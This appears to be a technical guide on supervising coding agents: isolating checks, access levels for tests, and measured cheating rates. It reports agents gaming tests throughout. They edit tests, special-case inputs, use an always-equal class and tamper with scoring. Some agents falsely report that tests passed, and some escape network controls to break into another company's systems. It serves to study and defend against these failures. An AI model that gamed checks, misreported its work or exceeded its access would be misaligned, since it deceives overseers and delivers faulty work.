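Retrying does not help if the check is impossible to satisfy. In Afoud and Wu's system, a judge reviewed each plan before the agent followed it. The judge rejected all five plans, usually because the plan did not guarantee that two things were the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so rewriting the plan could not satisfy the judge. The exchange ended only because Afoud and Wu had limited the number of rewrites. The agent then answered the question without a plan.

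The requirements can also be wrong. Huntley was using the Ralph method to build a programming language, and took a month to notice that the specification defined one keyword twice, for opposing purposes. By then the agent had wasted a lot of time on it. If the agent had been able to end the run by reporting the contradiction, Huntley might have noticed it sooner.

A check can also be possible to pass but too strict in practice, as LoopSkill's requirements were. In a single run, this can look the same as an impossible task, so a supervisor should compare failures across runs. If one check rejects nearly everything, a person should examine it before raising the limit on attempts.

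Letting an agent end a run by reporting that the task cannot be done also affects how it behaves. If the run can end only when the tests pass, an agent with a contradictory test can either keep failing or look for a way to cheat. In experiments with ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, some models cheated less when they could abort.

Agents can abuse this exit too, as LeanMarathon's workers did. A supervisor should therefore ask the agent to name a specific obstacle, such as two tests that demand opposite results, and use a program to confirm it where possible. If confirming it requires judgement, the supervisor should send the report to another model or a person.

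A run can end in an abstention on weaker evidence than it would need to end in a success, because an abstention adds nothing to the accepted files. When `/goal`'s evaluator returns "impossible", Claude Code records the goal as failed. If the evaluator was wrong, somebody has to restart the task, but no faulty code has been accepted as finished.

In the date example, suppose one test requires `parse_date` to reject 29 February 1900 and another requires it to accept that date. The agent could use all five attempts passing one test and failing the other. A useful abstention message would include the names of the two tests, their conflicting expectations quoted from the code, and the hash of the last checkpoint. The library's owner could then correct the wrong test and start a new run from that checkpoint.

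## How are the checks kept out of the agent's reach?

The binding check decides what the supervisor accepts, so an agent that can alter the check can get bad work accepted. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for measuring agents, have had a lot of trouble with this. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, cite BenchJack, an automated auditor that got almost full marks on nine out of ten popular benchmarks without doing the work they set. Five things need protection:

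| What needs protection | What can go wrong | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and expected outputs | The agent weakens a test, or copies an expected output into its code | Restore the official tests before every check, and keep some where the agent can't read them |
| Build tools and dependencies | An altered tool or library lets faulty code pass | Use a separate container with pinned versions |
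| The program that runs the checks | It skips tests or reports passes that never happened | Run it away from the agent and copy in only the permitted source files |
| Stored verdicts | The agent writes or changes a result | Keep a record and a file history that only the supervisor can write |
| Copies of the answer | The agent finds a finished solution instead of working one out | Remove them, hide later history and restrict the network |

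No single defence covers everything in the table. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) describes tests of agents that build machine-learning models, with scripted attacks on the program that computes the score and on the data reserved for testing. Each defence blocked one kind of attack, and only the combination blocked both. Without a script, agents tried to tamper with the scoring in about half of the runs. Locking the scoring program stopped this, but made a typical run about 25–31% longer.

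### A clean place to run the tests

The original SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of tasks from real software projects, ran its tests in the container where the agent had worked. A container is an isolated environment with its own files and installed programs, created from a saved image. The benchmark restored the test files before running the tests, but not the installed programs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) showed that a script could pass without editing any source code, by replacing a program that the tests relied on. In V2, the tests run in a new container made from the original image. Only a patch with the agent's changes is carried over from the old container, so a replaced program is left behind.

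Limiting what passes between the two containers leaves less to check. Cuadron and Gupta let only the project's Git data through. Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks, offers a separate container for the checker as an option and copies in only the files that the task lists. Harbor does not carry over running programs, so a task has to save anything the checker needs as a file.

Even the comparison that finds the agent's edits can go wrong if it uses settings from the agent's folder. For example, Git lets a project list files to ignore, and a change to that list could hide an edit. *sudo L7* (2026), which describes a set of engineering tasks for agents, therefore captures changes without relying on the project's Git settings. It also stops any programs the agent left running.

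Agents often have good reasons to edit tests, so a supervisor may want to allow it and then restore the official versions. Dan and colleagues replaced an instruction not to edit tests with this approach. Before each check, their program restores the files that the official tests use, removes any of the agent's test files that clash with them, and deletes cached copies of compiled code. These steps also protect honest agents. In 44 runs, an agent's edits to stored test outputs had prevented the official tests from being installed, and some cached files had made Python test the old code instead of the agent's fix.

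Pinning means fixing the exact version of every tool and library. If the container image already includes them, the check doesn't have to download anything, and a new release of a library can't change the result. But pinning doesn't protect the check if the agent can alter the local copy. When Dan and colleagues blocked network access, some agents that couldn't download a fix edited a stored library or supplied a made-up version of it. Neither change carried over to the fresh container because neither was in the patch.

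Verdicts must reach the supervisor without the agent being able to alter them. *sudo L7* takes each grade directly from the grader's output, and Cuadron and Gupta collect test results in memory, so neither relies on a report file that the submitted code could rewrite. The supervisor can then store the verdict in a history that the agents cannot write to, as Trellis does.

### Seven ways to pass without doing the task

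*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes seven classes of behaviour that can let a model pass without a real solution. The team reviewed logs from a Qwen-Turbo model working on bug-fixing tasks and recorded how often each behaviour appeared. The model passed in 60.0% of all runs.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
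| Visible-test overfitting | Writes code that suits only the tests it can see | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Repository-history mining | Searches the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Chooses its final edit by guessing how the grading works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changes the test settings or environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| External fix lookup | Searches elsewhere for information about the specific fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
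| Solution artifact retrieval | Obtains the finished fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Changes the tests or their expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The Qwen Team had already removed later commits from the project histories and disabled the network for tasks that didn't need it. Under these conditions, the five behaviours that exploit the environment itself were associated with below-average pass rates, while the two kinds of active search, external fix lookup and solution artifact retrieval, were associated with above-average rates. The team concludes that cleaning the environment beforehand is not enough, because a more capable agent may find routes that nobody anticipated.

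These figures are only correlations. An agent may tamper more when it is stuck on a hard task, which would lower the pass rate when it tampers even if tampering sometimes worked. Some of the behaviour counted as tampering was innocent. In one example of test-oracle tampering, the agent had only added a test file to reproduce a bug.

Isolation does little to prevent overfitting, because an agent can overfit while editing only the files it is allowed to edit. In the date example, an agent could treat 29 February in 2024, 2000 and 2400 as three special cases and pass all 40 tests. A hidden test for 29 February 2800 would expose this. Evaluator-aware patching is harder to detect because the resulting code can look ordinary.

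The Qwen Team's remedy was a monitor that read the log of each training run and reduced the reward for suspicious searches. On three benchmarks, the average share of runs that passed using a monitored shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the same monitor counted the shortcuts, so the count would leave out any that the model had learned to hide from it.

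### When the answer already exists

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that somebody has already fixed in a public project. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a study by the coding-tool company Cursor of how often agents find those fixes. A model read 731 logs of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%.

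Cursor then built a stricter harness. It replaces the project's history with a single commit before the agent starts, and restores the original only for scoring. It also blocks the network except for approved sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

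These drops are smaller than one might expect from the 63%. About 55% of all Opus 4.8's runs retrieved the fix and succeeded, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve most of those bugs unaided. Dan and colleagues found something similar when they blocked GitHub, the site that hosts most of these projects. One model had copied the official solution on 351 of the tasks it passed, and it still passed 237 of those after the block.

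Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report the same behaviour in evaluations run by CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST. CAISI allowed internet access in its coding evaluations so that agents could install packages, but in two of 498 tasks OpenAI's o3 used it to read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. Other agents edited the tests but gained nothing, because the scoring program restored them first. CAISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds, and its newest logs are from models such as GPT-5, so they are a poor guide to current agents. CAISI states in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its coding evaluations now run fully offline.

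Both accounts concern evaluation, which is meant to measure whether an agent can solve a problem that somebody else has already solved. In ordinary work, a known fix is usually welcome and a project's history often explains why the code looks the way it does, so hiding the history or blocking the web would make the agent less useful. Copying a Lean proof does not harm the result, because a valid proof from elsewhere still proves the theorem.

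A supervisor should keep hidden tests and their expected outputs off the agent's machine, because agents use whatever they can reach. In one of Cursor's tests, an agent tried to reproduce a bug with a program already installed in the container. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it.

Network restrictions also matter in ordinary work, and a list of approved sites isn't always enough. Houlamy and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped network controls through a package server they were allowed to use, and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face while looking for material related to their tasks.

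### Protected text in a file the agent must edit

A list of permitted files can't protect text that shares a file with the agent's work. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had this problem with CLEVER, a set of 161 programming tasks in Lean. Each task is one file, with tags that separate the fixed sections, such as the theorem, from the gaps the agent has to fill.

In early runs, an agent using the model Kimi K2.5 often changed the fixed sections, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem or rewriting a specification. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. Suppose a theorem states that a function sorts any list. If the agent adds the assumption that the list has at most one element, the theorem holds even for a function that returns its input unchanged.

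In Sosso and colleagues' system, the harness inspected Kimi's file before asking the agent whether it had succeeded. If a fixed section had changed or a new axiom had appeared, the harness itself restored the original text. If a tag was missing, it prompted the agent to put the tag back. In both cases, a message explained the violation and the agent continued working. Each check allowed three retries, after which the harness recorded a failure.

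Restoring only the protected text keeps the rest of the agent's work, whereas the supervisor in the date example discards the whole edit. The agent needs the message to understand why a proof that relied on an added assumption stops compiling once the assumption is removed. CLEVER's scoring program adds another safeguard by copying the agent's sections into a new file.

### Code that runs inside the checker

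Most software tests have to run the agent's code, and that code can interfere with the tests even in a clean container. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zeng and others moved the checks to a separate container and repeatedly strengthened them. The strongest attacking agent, which could read the checks, still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

Houlamy and colleagues' own system, SplitBench, also separates running the code from judging the results. The submitted code runs in a container that receives the test inputs but never the expected outputs. A trusted program outside the container, the Oracle, sends each input, receives the output and compares it with the expected one. In the date example, the Oracle would send "29 February 2000" and check the date that came back. Code that had taken over the container could return any output, but it would pass only by returning the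 correct date.

SplitBench also uses a new container for each test or group of tests, because one test can interfere with the next. One task in Terminal-Bench requires a single file that runs as both Python and C. Its original tests run the file both ways in the same environment, so the Python run could replace the compiled C program before the tests reach it.

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks to this design, and SplitBench agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. They then had agents attack the converted tasks with access to all the grading code but not the expected answers. Three quarters of the completed attacks failed. Most of the successful ones exploited weak tests already in the benchmarks, and none relied on a flaw in SplitBench.

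Building a Lean file can also run its author's code, because Lean lets people write their own proof-finding programs. The Lean Language Reference classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a tool called comparator for checking them. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as data and checks that data outside the sandbox, where the submitted code cannot interfere. It also confirms that the theorem statements and every definition they use match those in a trusted file. This separation is more complete than SplitBench's, because a finished proof covers every case and can be checked without running the agent's code again.

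According to Lean's page on comparator, the tool's guarantee holds only if nobody has already compiled the submission on the same machine, because the submitted code could have altered the trusted file. A supervisor that runs trial checks should therefore run them in a separate environment from the binding check.

### Errors in the supervisor and its checks

Isolation doesn't help if the trusted programs contain mistakes. In one of Houlamy and colleagues' converted tasks, the Oracle used a number from the submitted program to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the computer's memory. In SWE-Bench Pro, the program that read the test results for 47 tasks assigned some tests to the wrong file and dropped failures.

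Lean's kernel had two serious bugs in July 2026. Either could make it accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. The first could be exploited only by code running in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was unaffected (Lean 4.32.1 release notes, 2026). The second, reported six days later, could be exploited even with comparator (Lean 4.32.2 release notes, 2026).

That bug had already produced a false result. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an account of a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Ramana Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report.

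Comparator can also run several independently written kernels and require them all to agree. This reduces the risk, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in another checker, nanoda.

A supervisor can at least test its checks before a run begins. Dan and colleagues confirmed that, for each of their 642 tasks, the official solution passed and an empty patch failed. This test catches a check that accepts or rejects everything, but not one that misses a subtler fault.

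## What does the agent lose when it cannot run the checks?

Not letting the agent run the checks prevents some cheating, but it also keeps an honest agent from using them to find its own mistakes. In the date example, the first attempt failed because the agent had tried only one of the three failing dates. If it could have run all 40 tests, it would have seen the other two failures before submitting.

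Changing the tests, reading them and running them are separate permissions, so a supervisor can withhold one and allow the others.

### Six levels of access

| Access | What the agent gains | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| No sight of the checks | Nothing beyond the task description | Nothing |
| Pass or fail only | It knows whether to try again | One yes-or-no answer per submission |
| Error messages | It learns which cases fail and how | The inputs and expected outputs that appear in the messages |
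| Read-only tests | It can see what the tests require before it starts | Every expected output, which it can copy into its code |
| Trial checks on request | It can find and fix mistakes before submitting | Unlimited tries at getting past a weak test |
| Full write access | It can correct a wrong test and add new ones | The tests themselves, which it can weaken or delete |

A supervisor can combine the levels, for example by offering trial checks without letting the agent read the tests. The result can range from a single word to a full log.

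Any error message detailed enough to help an honest agent also helps a dishonest one. In the date example, the messages after the first attempt included 29 February in 2000 and 2400. An honest agent could work out from these dates that it had forgotten the rule for years divisible by 400, but a dishonest one could add them as special cases. A bare "fail" would have given a dishonest agent little to exploit, but it would also have left an honest one unable to tell whether the fault was in leap years, month names or somewhere else.

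### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents cheat at different levels of access. It takes short programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and uses a model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, so a function that should return 4 has to return 5 to pass. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input. No correct program can pass either version, so every pass is a cheat and nobody has to judge the agent's intentions.

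The team discarded any altered SWE-bench test that the official solution or an empty patch could still pass. That left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version, and another 103 tasks came from LiveCodeBench.

By default, the agents could read and write the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. They were told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

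The agents cheated in four main ways. Some edited the tests, and some wrote code that recognized a test's input and returned the expected answer. Others changed how the program compares values, so that a wrong result counted as equal to the expected one. Others tracked how many times a function had been called, so that it could return different answers for the same input. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

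When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, because an agent that can't see a wrong answer is unlikely to reproduce it. But the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and made editing the tests useless, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. The other three ways of cheating still worked because they need only the agent's own code. They recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only where possible.

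Hidden tests can reject good work if they require something that the task never mentions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests import a function by a name that isn't in the problem description, so many valid solutions fail with an import error. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* makes a similar complaint about a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program by running it and reading limited documentation. The hidden tests cover undocumented commands that the agent has no way of knowing about.

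A supervisor can avoid some of these failures by including the required names and formats in the task while keeping the test inputs and expected outputs hidden. Faulty tests are a harder problem, because an agent can't report a mistake in a test it can't see. The project's owner may then learn of the mistake only after a series of unexplained failures.

### More attempts, and a way to give up

Letting agents submit several times with feedback, instead of once, raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. In one run, GPT-5 submitted honest solutions that failed five times, then passed by wrapping the tested value in a class that compares as equal to any text.

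Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how many tasks have a faulty test. If the same rates held in ordinary work, feedback would add 3 honest passes per 100 tasks with sound tests and 5 cheats per 100 tasks with faulty ones. If an accepted cheat did ten times as much harm as a lost pass, feedback would do more good than harm as long as fewer than about 6% of tasks had a faulty test. If the two were equally harmful, the limit would be about 38%.

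Giving the agent an honest way to stop can reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by submitting a fixed phrase that asked for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option slightly lowered success on the original tasks, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on work they could have finished.

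Stricter instructions also reduced cheating. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated on 92% with a loose prompt and on 1% with a strict one that told it to stop if it found a flawed test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. A strict prompt therefore helps, but it is a poor substitute for restricting access.

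### Results from newer models

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages don't describe current agents. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reran the LiveCodeBench tasks in November 2026 with three Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. All the cheating occurred on one-off tasks, and each time the agent wrote its code to fit the faulty test.

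Ghosh's agents could read, edit and run the tests. Of the 55 cheats Ghosh examined, 16 were already in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any test. The number of failures in a row predicted cheating no better than chance. The agents apparently read the test file, noticed the wrong value and wrote code to match it.

This suggests reading the expected answers can lead to cheating even without the pressure of repeated failure. If so, a trial check that runs hidden tests may be safer than a test file the agent can read. But Ghosh did not compare the two, and the tasks were small, with a faulty line that was easy to see. Ghosh also describes the timing analysis as exploratory.

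Adding one sentence to the prompt again made a large difference. On the same 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times with the ordinary prompt, 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 times when told "This session is recorded", and once when told not to special-case tests. Its success rate on the original tasks barely changed, although Ghosh used only 30 of them and could have missed a small drop.

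Other recent studies also found high rates of cheating. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs on impossible coding tasks, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about written dilemmas. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers work from mathematical research to office tasks, finds that current frontier models still cheat often.

How often an agent cheats depends on more than whether it can run the tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments in which agents from six frontier models worked on ImpossibleBench problems, and all of them could run the visible tests. The experiments give causal evidence that cheating can spread from one agent to another, so a supervisor that shows agents earlier accepted work might also spread a cheat it failed to catch.

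Asking the agent what it did can help, but not reliably. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the agent clearly explained the conflict to the user at the end of only 72 of 264 cheating runs.

### What compiler feedback adds in Lean

Two studies from 2026 measured how much an agent gains from running a check itself. In both, the agent had to translate a textbook theorem into a Lean statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof.

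*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo et al., 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 on 400 theorems, switching three tools on and off in all eight combinations. *Feedback* let the agent compile its statement and read the errors. *Search* let it look up names in Mathlib and search the web. *Drafting* gave it a first version from Herald, a smaller model trained for Lean. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) repeated the design on 227 statements.

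A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for meaning. One of the judges was the model the agent was built on. The table gives percentages of all the statements in each study.

| Tools | Compiled, 400 theorems | Faithful, 400 theorems | Compiled, 227 statements | Faithful, 227 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 19.8 | 23.8 | 19.8 |
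| Drafting | 30.3 | 24.5 | 28.6 | 24.7 |
| Search | 45.5 | 33.0 | 48.0 | 35.2 |
| Drafting and search | 50.0 | 36.0 | 53.3 | 37.0 |
| Feedback | 91.5 | 61.3 | 89.4 | 55.9 |
| Feedback and drafting | 93.5 | 58.8 | 91.2 | 53.7 |
| Feedback and search | 87.3 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 58.1 |
| All three | 89.5 | 60.5 | 87.2 | 57.7 |

The researchers measured each tool's effect by comparing the average of the four combinations that included it with the average of the four that didn't. On the 400 theorems, feedback raised the share of faithful translations by 32.3 percentage points, search by 6.8 and drafting by 0.9. In the second study, the gains were 27.2, 8.5 and 1.0 points. The studies share authors and textbooks, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

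Search works partly by checking individual names in Lean, so it gives the agent limited access to the checker. It added 12.4 points in the first study when the agent had no feedback, but only 1.2 when the agent could compile the whole statement. Even then, search reduced how often the agent compiled its statement by over a quarter.

Many of the translations that feedback added were valid Lean but had the wrong meaning. In the second study, feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were translations that the judges rejected as unfaithful. The judges were somewhat too strict, since people who reviewed the full agent's 67 translations that compiled but failed this test agreed that 54 were wrong.

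One of those 54 concerned the textbook claim that a set of square matrices closed under multiplication and inverses must contain the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. The Lean statement compiled, and one of the two judges gave it 10 out of 10.

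Longer repair sessions were less likely to end in a faithful translation. Among runs with feedback, 82.9% of those that took one or two steps ended in one, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements take longer, so the repairs may not have caused the errors. But a supervisor could use the number of trial checks to decide which statements a person should read first.

Newer models need less help with this task. With no tools and one attempt at each of the 227 statements, GPT-6 Astra had 94.3% of its translations compile and Claude Opus 5.5 had 96.0%, compared with 87.2% for the full GPT-5.2 agent. Feedback could therefore raise the newer models' compile rates by only about 4 to 6 points. However, these models may have seen the public textbooks in training, which could have raised their scores. Complete proofs leave more room for errors, as Aria's retries showed.

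### What a trial check saves

An invented example shows how trial checks save time. Suppose a binding cycle takes 12 minutes, a trial check takes 2, and each attempt has a 0.25 chance of being correct. On average, the agent needs 1 / 0.25 = 4 attempts.

```
Without trial checks:  4 × 12      = 48 minutes
With trial checks:     4 × 2 + 12  = 20 minutes
```

Without trial checks, the agent uses a full binding cycle on every attempt, instead of testing each one for 2 minutes and submitting only the one that passes.

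The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the chance of success never changes, and that the trial check always agrees with the binding check. It leaves out the agent's editing time, which would add the same amount to both totals. In practice, the agent should learn from the error messages, and that would shorten both totals.

Trial checks also make it less likely that a run ends too early. If the supervisor allows five binding attempts and the agent has no trial checks, all five will fail in about 24% of runs (0.75⁵). With trial checks, the agent's failed attempts before it submits don't count towards the limit.

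Trial checks can waste time when the agent is usually right. If each attempt has a 0.9 chance of success, the average time is 13.3 minutes without trial checks and 14.2 minutes with them. In general, if a binding cycle takes *B* minutes and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a trial check saves time only if it takes less than *B*(1 − *p*) minutes. That limit is 9 minutes in the first example and 1.2 minutes when the success rate is 0.9.

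### Spotify's verifiers

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes agents that change code across thousands of the company's software components without direct supervision. Each agent can read the relevant code, edit it and call one tool to verify the result. Surrounding programs do everything else, including sending the code to the shared project.

That tool uses a set of verifiers to format, build and test the code. The system chooses them based on the files in the project. If it finds `pom.xml`, the configuration file for the Java build tool Maven, it runs the Maven verifier. The agent is told that it can call the tool, but not which programs will run.

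Running the checks outside the agent mainly saves space in its context window, because the agent doesn't have to learn several build systems or read their long logs. Many verifiers return only the most relevant error messages after a failure and a very short message after a success. The agent gets the detail it needs for a repair, although a verifier that trims too much could remove the line that explains the fault.

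The agent can choose to call the verifiers while it works, but the system always runs all the relevant ones before it opens a pull request (a request to add the change to the shared code). With Claude Code, a stop hook triggers this final run. If a verifier fails, the system shows the user the error instead of opening a pull request.

After the other verifiers finish, a judge compares the changes with the original prompt. Spotify added it because some agents went beyond their instructions, such as by reorganizing code or switching off unreliable tests. The judge rejects about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrects its work in half of those, leaving roughly one session in eight with an unresolved objection. Spotify had not evaluated the judge's accuracy, so some of those objections may be wrong.

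Spotify considers it a minor annoyance when the agent fails to produce a pull request. It is more frustrating when the agent opens one that fails continuous integration (CI), the official checks that run automatically on each proposed change, because an engineer has to decide whether to fix half-broken code. The worst outcome is a change that passes CI but does the wrong thing.

The verifiers in the post run only on Linux computers with x86 processors. iPhone apps need a Mac, and some of Spotify's servers use ARM processors. For that software, the agent has either no suitable trial check or one that runs under different conditions from the real product.

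### When local and official checks differ

In *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, Holloran (2026) describes five months of running coding agents whose tests often passed locally and then failed in CI. In one case, two agents renamed parts of the CI configuration without noticing that some tests depended on the old names. Both reported that the tests passed. When Holloran asked, one admitted it had read only the end of the output.

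Most of the false reports had a more innocent cause. The agents had run the wrong checks, or the right checks in the wrong environment:

| Difference | What the agent saw | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter style check | The ordinary style check passed | CI also looked for duplicated code, and 2 of 7 pull requests failed in one run |
| A separate type check | The style checks and tests passed | CI found a value of the wrong type in a test file |
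| A production build | The style check and tests passed | The build moved some files and could no longer find an import |
| A missing setup step | Tests failed in a fresh copy of the project | They ran once a setup command had created the missing files |
| A different version of Node, which runs JavaScript | All 3,933 tests passed on version 24 | One test failed twice in CI, where the project specified version 26 |

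The test failed on version 26 because of a millisecond's difference in timing. It created a cookie that was supposed to expire immediately, but version 26 ran fast enough to read the cookie before the clock advanced. An agent could not have found this fault by rereading the code or rerunning the tests on version 24.

Mismatches between the trial check and the binding check reduce the time that trial checks save. Suppose the trial check never rejects correct work, but only a fraction *r* of the attempts that pass it also pass the binding check. The average time in the earlier example becomes 8 + 12/*r* minutes. If 2 of every 7 trial passes fail the binding check, as with the pull requests in the table, *r* is 5/7 and the average rises from 20 minutes to about 25. If the trial check accepts everything, *r* is 0.25 and the average is 56 minutes, longer than with no trial check.

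The missing setup step caused the opposite error, making local tests fail even when the agent's work was correct. Several agents in one run had to find the setup command themselves. An agent that doesn't find it may keep changing correct code or give up on a task it has already finished.

Holloran now gives agents the exact commands that CI runs and tells them to use the specified version of Node if a failure seems unrelated to their changes. Agents must also copy the test program's summary line, such as "3933 passed (3933)", into their reports. This makes it harder for them to skim the output, but Holloran still relies on them to follow the instructions and copy the line honestly. Trellis avoids both problems by using the same checker for trial and binding checks.

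A shared checker can still give different results at different times. One of Holloran's pull requests passed at 03:13 and failed at 03:20 with no change to the code, because somebody had published a new security warning about a library the code used. A supervisor can find out whether an edit caused such a failure by running the same check on the last checkpoint. If the checkpoint now fails in the same way, having the agent repair its edit is unlikely to help.

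## Do strict gates produce better software?

Two experiments from 2026 that seem to disagree measured different outcomes. In the *Proof-or-Stop* experiment, Huang and colleagues counted false acceptances and found that a strict gate almost eliminated them. Zhao and colleagues counted solved tasks in the LoopSkill trial, where the strictest workflow solved half as many as an ordinary coding agent.

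To judge a gate, we need to know both how many faulty patches it stops and how many correct ones it lets through. Suppose an agent produces 100 patches, of which 70 are correct and 30 are faulty. With no gate, the supervisor accepts all 100. A gate that rejects everything stops the 30 faulty patches but also blocks the 70 correct ones, so the supervisor delivers nothing.

### Fewer false acceptances

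Huang and colleagues carried out 9,240 runs on 24 coding tasks, all with models from one family. Their conditions included a plain loop, in which the agent kept working within a fixed compute budget. Advisory review added a critic to examine the work, but its verdict was not binding. In the gated loop, work could advance only with a passing review and fresh evidence about the current files.

Each condition included 1,800 "injected" runs, in which the experimenters planted a problem. The table shows how many of these runs produced work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

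| Condition | Passed visible tests, failed hidden ones | Share of 1,800 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 31 | 1.7% |
| Advisory review | 14 | 0.8% |
| Gated loop | 2 | 0.1% |

The team preregistered gated loop versus plain loop as its main comparison. The two differed by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.5).

Advisory review alone came with 17 fewer bad results than the plain loop, and enforcing the review came with another 12 fewer. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to enforcement rather than to the added reviewer, but these counts suggest that both contributed. Enforcement removed most of the bad results that remained under advisory review, and according to the project's own page it used almost the same number of tokens. If a workflow already includes a critic, enforcing the critic's verdict looks like an improvement that adds few tokens.

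The percentages come from runs with planted problems, so they don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary work. The 1,800 runs also cover at most 24 tasks, so a few awkward tasks could account for most of the 31 failures.

The error rate also depends on how much work the gated loop accepted. Two bad results in 1,800 runs is a very low rate if the loop accepted most of its work, but if it accepted only 100 pieces, 2% of what it delivered was wrong. The three counts don't show which case applies, because they leave out the correct work that each condition accepted or rejected.

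Huang and colleagues also tried 18 kinds of tampering with the receipts that store the evidence, and their system rejected them all. But a perfect score depends on which faults the testers thought of. Bhardwaj and colleagues' gates accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, though the team had used the same collection of faults to find and repair weaknesses in those gates. When they froze the gates and introduced new kinds of fault, the gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged work.

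Retries increase the chance that a gate will accept a faulty patch. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 2% of faulty patches, and an agent submits five different faulty patches in a row. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. A loop that retries until a patch passes therefore needs a more accurate gate than a single attempt does.

### Fewer solved tasks

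Zhao and colleagues compared three agent setups on 20 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Every run started with the same issue description and a clean copy of the project, and had a 30-minute limit. One setup used an ordinary coding agent alone. Another added a reviewer, which could send the work back once. The strict setup used all of LoopSkill, including its coordinator and the State Gateway's checks on evidence.

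At the end of each run, a separate program froze whatever patch existed and scored it with hidden tests, whether or not the workflow had finished.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 14 of 20 | 70.0% |
| Agent and reviewer | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 | 36.8% |

The last two rows have 19 runs each because the experimenters discarded one run from each. In one discarded run, the agent could draw on an earlier solution through the platform's memory, and in the other it had come across private material.

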